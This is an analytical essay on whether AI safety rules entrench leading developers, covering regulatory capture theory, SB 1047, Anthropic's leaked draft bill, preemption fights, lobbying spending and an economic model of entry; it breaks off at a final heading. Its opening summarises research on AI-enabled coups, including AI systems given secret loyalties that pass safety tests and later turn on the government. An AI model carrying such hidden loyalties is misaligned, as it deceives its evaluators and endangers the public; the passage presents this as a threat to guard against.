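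In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden explain how a few people could use AI to seize a country. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could remove that protection. A head of government could replace those people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their safety tests and later turn on the government. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop it.

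To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to enforce rules against such uses, search their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which is possible only if there is more than one good supplier.

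Some technical researchers also favour a wider market. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that a few companies racing to dominate AI have reasons to test too little and underreport risks. They propose software that sends each question to the most suitable of thousands of models, including small specialist ones. Two of the ten authors work at Apart Research, which does AI safety research, but six have ties to Martian, which sells this kind of routing.

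Some campaigners want development to stop. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants no company to build superintelligence. A halt would affect the leading companies first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, so OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while companies behind it could have kept working until they caught up. On 19 November 2026 more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build still more powerful AI without human direction. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned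 from the company in September over safety.

### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the day of that protest. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The center's own newsletter reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

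*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three main reasons. Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement is dangerous, yet presents it to investors as one of its main advantages. In February 2026 it weakened its safety policy by dropping promises to pause development unilaterally. It also lobbied to weaken safety bills. The statement itself accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is close to what Sacks had said a year earlier.

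The heads of many of the movement's best-known campaigning groups signed, including Soares, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, along with several leaders of PauseAI. So did people who usually oppose them, such as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also signed. Hendrycks said that the signatories disagree about almost everything but share a fear of any company that comes to believe "its own dominance is the greater good".

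If these people were working with Anthropic to give it control of AI, it would be strange for them to attack the company just before its flotation. The criticism wasn't new. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of an earlier complaint that Anthropic's governance was weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. In October 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rejected the company's proposed federal law on safety grounds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

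Critics who treat Anthropic and the AI safety movement as one can blame the wrong people for a law. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the rush of state regulation. But Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* recounts that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped write SB 1047, and that Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement.

The statement doesn't show that its signatories want many developers, because someone who wants a halt and someone who wants open models for everyone could both sign it. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, may also have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. The disagreement isn't simply between Anthropic and everyone else, either. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the safety community, and the company says it wants to make rivals compete on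 safety.

Coxon's account of his former colleagues is better evidence for the critics. He said in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* that they understand the dangers but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". People who believe this have a sincere reason, apart from greed, to want their own company ahead of the others. They might support a rule that held competitors back without thinking of it as self-serving.

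### Would a halt protect the leaders?

Campaigners for a halt could help the leading companies without meaning to. A ban on training models more powerful than today's would prevent anyone from overtaking the current leaders. A limit on computing power could have the same effect. The leaders would also keep their customers, their data and the chips they use to run their models.

Whether this happens depends on where the limit is and what happens to existing models. Suppose the leaders trained their best models with 100 units of computing power and the nearest challengers used 30. Under a limit of 100, the challengers could more than triple their computing power while the leaders could not increase theirs. The gap would probably narrow, since much of a leader's advantage comes from releasing a better model before competitors match the last one. If the limit were 20 and companies could keep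 selling existing models, the objection would be right, because the leaders would own models that nobody else could legally train. If companies instead had to withdraw every model above that limit, the leaders would lose the most.

Even the first of these limits might not make companies equal. A company with more chips and researchers could find better ways to train a model of the permitted size and keep them secret. A ban on recursive self-improvement would help, because it would stop a leader from using its own best AI to speed up that research. Lawmakers could also attach Davidson and Hadshar's remedies to the halt, requiring the leaders to sell cheap access to their models while it lasted.

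Exceptions threaten competition more than a limit that applies to everyone. The plan for an international project would set a threshold of 10^27 FLOP but let one developer exceed it, so the companies the project hired would pull further ahead each year while the others waited for approval. Campaigners who ask for a halt with no exceptions want something quite different, but a government might respond by setting the threshold and then adding exceptions.

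### How far the premise is true

Premise 1 is wrong as a description of the safety movement as a whole. It is true of the people who have proposed a single project, and they say so openly. It is partly true of those who would restrict access to weights or require approval for the largest training runs. They would accept fewer developers for the sake of safety, though few of them treat that as a goal. It is false of the researchers who fear AI-enabled coups, whose remedies would weaken a dominant developer, and of the campaigners who want nobody to build superintelligence.

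Critics would do better to ask how likely a person thinks AI is to escape human control. People who think it very likely have more reason to accept a monopoly, or a halt to AI development, than those who worry mainly about who will control AI. Many people in the movement worry about both, and evidence about either danger could change their views on how many developers there should be.

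## Regulatory capture: what counts as it and what the lobbying record shows

AI companies could turn safety rules to their own advantage, whatever the campaigners who asked for those rules intended. Economists have studied this problem in other industries for more than fifty years, and their work helps distinguish a captured rule from one that a company merely likes.

### Stigler, Yandle and the theory of capture

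George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry might want four things from the state: subsidies, control over new competitors, help against rival products and fixed prices. He argued that most industries would prefer control over entry to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new competitors who would take a share of them. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

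Stigler also used the example of weight limits on trucks, which sound sensible because heavy trucks can damage roads. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. The limits in Texas and Louisiana made sense only as protection for railways. A truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, and so competing with the railway, could carry only 7,000. When Stigler compared the states, he found that they tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. Both private interests and the public's interest in its roads seem to have shaped the limits.

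Stigler also noticed that politics gives small companies more influence than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers follow the same pattern.

George Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version of Stigler's argument. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug trials, which may do more good than harm but cost so much that large, established firms can handle them far more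 easily than small innovators. A rule can therefore hinder small companies even when it isn't the result of capture.

Andreessen's essay borrows the terms "Bootleggers" and "Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who introduced them in 1983. Yandle's example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers liked having no legal competition on Sundays. Because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, the bootleggers didn't have to state their own.

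The bootleggers in such an alliance often care most about the details. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, regulators made new coal-fired power stations remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to cancel the advantage of cleaner western coal, which a simple limit on emissions would not have done. This suggests looking at how an AI rule is written as well as who wants it.

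The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists, though it adds that such alliances need not be cynical. Yandle's theory predicts that politicians will find it easy to pass rules that have both kinds of support. Federal AI law doesn't fit that prediction well. Legislation was still largely stalled in late November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

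### How to show that capture has happened

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a book they edited. Someone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, clearly enough that other people could dispute it.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
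3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

Most people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture skip the first test and assume the second is met. A company's meetings with legislators are relevant evidence for the third test, but they prove little alone, because legislators also need to learn how AI works and the companies know the most about it.

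Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a completely different one. Under weak capture, an industry has made the rule less useful but still better than no rule. The centralisation argument concludes that lawmakers should reject safety rules, and only strong capture supports that conclusion. If capture is weak, lawmakers would do better to repair the rule.

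The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are especially prone to capture. He listed conditions that make capture likely or harmful: the public knows little about the industry, the technology is complex, people are in a moral panic about it, no prominent interest group opposes the rules, the rules could have large economic effects, and the industry already has a strong influence on society. Metcalf thought that AI safety rules met most or all of these conditions, and he recommended ways to prevent capture and to limit the damage if it happens.

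Several of these conditions clearly hold. The one about opposing groups does not, since investors, open-source developers and some of the largest technology companies have all campaigned against safety rules. We also can't infer from the other conditions which way an industry will push. Officials who don't understand a technology may accept a company's advice to write a strict rule that only that company can meet, or its assurance that no rule is needed.

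For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely which of these they expected. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

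The experts mentioned these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research centres or supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing favourable examples and withholding details of training data |
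| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping the coverage that policymakers read |

Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully enough to think about protecting them. That is no longer true, as Anthropic's flotation showed. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is an argument against premise 3. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors would have to pay for it too.

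Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The study is small, took place before most of the fight over SB 1047, and counts what experts worried about rather than what companies achieved. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including those from Andreessen and LeCun, because the complaints seem self-serving.

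*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab, searched 100 news articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence, and found 249 cases. This is useful evidence that companies try to influence policy, but it can't show how often they succeed, because a news report of lobbying doesn't establish what lawmakers would have done without it.

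### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered modified versions of those models if a developer spent more than $10 million modifying them.

Before training a covered model, developers would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to publish their safety plans with sensitive details removed, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have protected whistleblowers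 and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Developers would not have needed a licence, but they would have had to judge for themselves whether a release was lawful.

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill and said that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government |
| Google and Meta | Opposed the bill |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes in July, and in August said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
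| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported the bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Opposed the bill; more than 100 start-ups joined Y Combinator in a letter against it |

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including people at companies that opposed it.

After criticism from the industry, Wiener dropped the bill's proposed state agency for frontier models in August. He also amended it so that the attorney general could not seek penalties for poor precautions until they had caused harm or an imminent threat, a change close to what Anthropic had asked for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

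Whether any of this was capture depends on the first test. If the public interest lay in preventing catastrophes, policy moved away from it twice, with the amendments and with the veto, and the companies had pushed for both. The link between their efforts and the result is fairly clear for the amendments but weaker for the veto, because academics and members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, and Newsom's stated reason was not the companies' main complaint.

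If the public interest lay in keeping the market open, the charge of capture through strict rules fails the second and third tests. The bill never became law, so it excluded nobody, and most of the companies it would supposedly have protected tried to stop it. Newsom also complained that the bill left small models alone, which is almost the opposite of the centralisation argument.

The opposition of large companies is good evidence that they were not behind the bill, but it doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to competition. A rule might bring a leading company $50 million a year in business that it would otherwise lose to newcomers, but cost it $80 million in audits and legal risk. The company would fight the rule even though it would keep newcomers out. A company could also oppose a state bill while hoping for a federal rule that suited it better. OpenAI opposed SB 1047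 15 months after Altman asked Congress to introduce licences.

Start-up investors and the largest developers both opposed the bill, which is more telling. If the bill had mainly moved business from start-ups to large companies, the large companies should have welcomed it. They seem to have expected to lose more from it than they gained. Musk may have supported it out of self-interest, because xAI was behind the leaders and might have gained if the law slowed them down, but then the law would have helped a challenger catch up rather than protected the market leaders.

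### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which gave critics a much better view of what the company wanted. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Most of the argument was about three other parts of the draft.

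The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

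Independent evaluators would examine each company and its models, and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The draft would also have preempted some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, meaning that federal law would override them. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would not have overridden state laws on child safety and civil rights.

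Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that it made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Calvin pointed out that the draft required a judge to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because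 of catastrophic risks.

Hashim gave the draft credit for its provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that do AI research, but he thought the rest was the work of a company trying to protect itself from the government. Anthropic had reason to try, because during the summer the Trump administration had imposed export controls that shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico described as a "whirlwind series of phone calls".

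Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then replied to critics in a longer statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that the blocking power could be abused, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the power was never used. The limits of $1 billion and 50 people came from existing Californian law, and he was willing to reconsider them.

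Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with Politico's account of a clause forbidding any other agency to suspend a model. Mowshowitz rejected Cimino's comparison with workplace safety and chemical risks because mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to block a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also worried that the government's only source of information from inside a company might be an evaluator the company had chosen.

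Amodei returned to the subject on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said he had not read the draft himself. He said his team had gone further than he intended by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and had made the preemption language too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join its lobbying in person. A week earlier, he had published five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), the principles met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

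The draft plainly meets half of the third test, since a company wrote the text of a law and took it to legislators. The company's intent is less certain. Anthropic had just dealt with arbitrary officials and might sincerely have feared them, but the same clauses would also have protected its business. The first test is in dispute, because people disagree about whether a government that can't stop a model is more dangerous than one that can stop any model it likes. The draft fails the second test for now, because Congress has not adopted it and the company has promised to rewrite part of it. If Congress did replace a stronger bill with this one, safety advocates would have a good case for calling it regulatory capture.

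However, they would have a case about weak rules, while the centralisation argument is about rules that are too strict for newcomers. The draft's limits on blocking would have protected every frontier developer, including Anthropic's competitors. The two complaints also conflict, because if evaluators competed to offer cheap and undemanding audits, as Bullock expects, a new company would find the law easier to comply with.

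### Preemption

In what Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", an industry makes regulation of its own conduct weaker than the public interest requires, which is the opposite of what Stigler's railways wanted. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed gave several examples, such as exempting particular companies or moving duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. Newcomers can seek such changes as well as market leaders. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the AI company Mistral, who lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

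Companies can also influence regulation through voluntary safety work. One interviewee said that when companies announce their own safety policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, they essentially set the agenda for regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases can all direct regulators' attention in ways that suit a company. This doesn't make the safety work worthless, and a government with little expertise may sensibly start from what companies already do. But it should then check whether those practices are enough.

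In the United States, the main struggle over weak rules has been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025, in exchange for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn, supporters tried again and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

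A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered federal rules in return for a three-year preemption of state laws, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a later version as the FRONTIER Act in July. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in October, and Bot Mutiny reports that Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

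Federal preemption of state AI laws could make the market more or less concentrated. Andreessen Horowitz often argues that a single national rule might help newcomers, because fifty different state laws would be harder for a start-up to follow than for Google. This argument is stronger against state laws that apply to every business that uses AI than against those on catastrophic risk, which mostly exempt small developers. When a company asks Congress to override a law that covers only the largest developers, the override would benefit only those developers.

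The attempts to pass preemption meet the third of Carpenter and Moss's tests but not the second, because Congress had not enacted it by December 2026. New York is a better example of a change in policy. Technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she secured changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Someone who thinks the original version served the public better could reasonably call this capture, though only weak capture, because New York still has a law that developers must obey.

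### Who spends the money

Most of the lobbying money comes from industry. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and companies and their associations had hired 85% of them. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so they overstate what Meta in particular spent on AI.

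Election spending is larger. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave with his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

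Lonsdale was among the first backers of Leading the Future. He later complained that people at OpenAI were funding campaigns for regulation. Such campaigns exist, but OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors on Lonsdale's side.

The best-funded group on the other side is Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and they hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026, and a super PAC affiliated with the group bought advertisements for Bores. At that point, the sums announced against state regulation were several times as large as those in favour of it.

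Philanthropists had been paying for influence longer. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows who work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that a funder with ties to Anthropic and OpenAI was paying people who might help write the rules for both companies. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a philanthropist's influence counts as capture only if it serves the regulated industry. Voters may still want to know who pays for advice to Congress.

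Stigler would have looked first at Anthropic's $20 million donation, because it came from a regulated company that wanted more regulation. The money may have improved Anthropic's reputation or won it friends in Congress. It is less likely to have protected Anthropic from competition by start-ups, because the RAISE Act, whose sponsor the money helped, applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

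## Whether the cost of safety rules keeps new companies out

Andreessen and Coulter argue that large companies can afford the lawyers and compliance staff a new law requires, while new companies can't. Whether these costs would keep anyone out of frontier AI depends on what else a new company has to pay for.

### How concentrated frontier AI already is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the index for companies that sell the use of large language models:

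| Quarter | HHI | Equal-sized companies that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over those three years, while the Chinese company DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market, down from about 95%. The paper classes the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated", but it uses an old American standard that set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. The competition authorities lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and by the newer standard the market is still highly concentrated.

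These figures cover at most the first three months that California's SB 53 was in force. The market became concentrated, and then less so, with almost no influence from American safety laws.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why so few companies compete at the frontier. Training a model is a fixed cost, paid once however many customers the company has, while answering each question is cheap. A company with more customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer, and it can sell the same model to hospitals, banks and programmers.

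That fixed cost has grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that training cost $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and a forecast that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

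Computing power makes up the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to a February 2026 Epoch AI analysis that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites. Korinek and Vipra quote an estimate that Nvidia alone supplied 98% of the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024.

Data and staff are scarce too. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a new company can't freely gather the data that the first developers did. Large technology companies also have private data from search, email and video. AI researchers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful, so a new company often has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders.

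Many start-ups have dealt with these costs by partnering with cloud companies, which own the data centres. By late 2024 Microsoft had provided close to $14 billion to OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud supplier, while Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. These partnerships give start-ups access to chips, but also leave them dependent on a potential competitor. Some start-ups have in effect been absorbed by their larger partners. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed a $650 million licensing deal with the company. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for this deal and for similar ones at Adept and Character.ai.

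A company with enough money can still enter the market. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had released one of the world's three highest-ranked models. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. But the sums AI companies raise have grown since then. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in its October 2024 funding round, and Anthropic's flotation two years later raised more than ten times as much.

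Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether the market will become more concentrated. Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, but the market is also growing. Like Howard, they think the company with the best model could use it to extend its lead, whatever the law requires.

### What counts as the market

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, predicted that there would be a few companies at the frontier and competition among less advanced models. A customer who wants to summarise emails can choose from many models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds through a single interface and lets software developers name one model as a fallback for another. But a customer who needs the best model for difficult research may have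 only three or four to choose from.

Products built on these models form a third market. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which adapt OpenAI's models to make assistants for lawyers. They say that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than $100 million, over twice Epoch AI's figure, but that most firms can afford to adapt an existing model to their own data.

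Market shares also don't show how easily customers could leave. Customers who use a service like OpenRouter can change models quickly. But switching can be expensive once a business has built its software and working habits around one developer's model, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A newcomer then has to offer a model that is better by enough to justify switching.

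People who make the centralisation argument often switch between these markets without saying so. Their conclusion is about frontier developers, because those companies might gain power over everyone else. But their examples of heavy paperwork usually involve small businesses, most of which will never train a frontier model. A law could close half the companies that make AI legal assistants without changing the number of frontier developers.

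### How a fixed cost affects entry

A standard economic model shows how much the size of a business matters. Suppose n identical companies sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell. If they sell Q units in total, the price is P = a − bQ, where a is the price at which nobody would buy and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs c to supply, and each company also pays a fixed cost, F.

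A company that sells q units makes a profit of (P − c)q − F. Selling one more unit brings in P but lowers the price of its other units, which reduces its revenue by bq. It therefore expands until P − bq = c, or P − c = bq. The companies are identical, so Q = nq, and substituting this into the price equation gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). Before fixed costs, each company earns (P − c)q = bq², which equals (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²).

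New companies enter until the last one only just covers its fixed cost. Setting the earnings equal to F gives

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

So n + 1 falls in proportion to the square root of the fixed cost, and quadrupling F halves it. The effect of a rule depends on the percentage it adds to F, and the same $10 million can be a trivial percentage for one company and a ruinous one for another. The figures below are illustrative:

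| Fixed cost before the rule | Fixed cost after a $10 million rule | n + 1 before | n + 1 after | Change in n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.01 billion | 6 | 5.97 | −0.5% |
| $100 million | $110 million | 10 | 9.5 | −4.7% |
| $5 million | $15 million | 20 | 11.5 | −42% |

In the market with the $5 million fixed cost, the rule cuts the number of companies from 19 to 10. The market with the billion-dollar fixed cost would probably keep all five of its companies, because the last company in a real market rarely only just breaks even. The rule would drive out the fifth company only if its earnings were within 1% of its fixed cost. To lower n + 1 by a tenth in that market, a rule would have to cost about $235 million.

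This is why thresholds matter. A law that applied the $10 million rule to everyone would do nearly all its damage to competition among the small companies. If the law exempted them, there would still be 19 companies. But nobody would regulate the exempt companies' models, which matters little if only very expensive models are dangerous, and more if Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous too.

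The example assumes that frontier training stays expensive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers, and attributes it to a more efficient kind of model rather than cheaper chips. If every developer could train a billion-dollar model for a sixty-third of the price, the fixed cost would be about $16 million and the same rule would lower n + 1 by 22%. Cheaper training would let more companies in, but a fixed compliance cost would then matter much more.

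### What the model leaves out

Frontier developers choose how much to spend on training, and each spends more to beat the others, whereas the model treats F as given. If companies respond to a larger market by building bigger AI models, market growth may not leave room for newcomers, with or without regulation.

The companies in the model also compete less fiercely than real ones sometimes do. Korinek and Vipra describe leading developers in 2024 undercutting one another until their prices barely covered the cost of running their AI models. Companies that sold identical products at such prices would never recover their training costs, and eventually only one might survive.

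Safety rules can also burden companies with delay and legal liability, which are hard to include in F. A six-month delay could harm a start-up far more than a $10 million bill, because the start-up has to pay its staff while it waits and its investors may lose patience. Liability is even harder to include than delay, because nobody knows in advance how large it will be.

The model also implies that free entry produces too many companies, which is a problem for the other side of the argument. Each newcomer has to pay the whole fixed cost again, but takes some of its customers from existing companies. In the market with 19 companies, customers and companies together would be best off with about six. This result depends on the products being identical. If nobody can predict which new product will succeed, a company that enters after the first six might have the best idea.

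### What compliance costs

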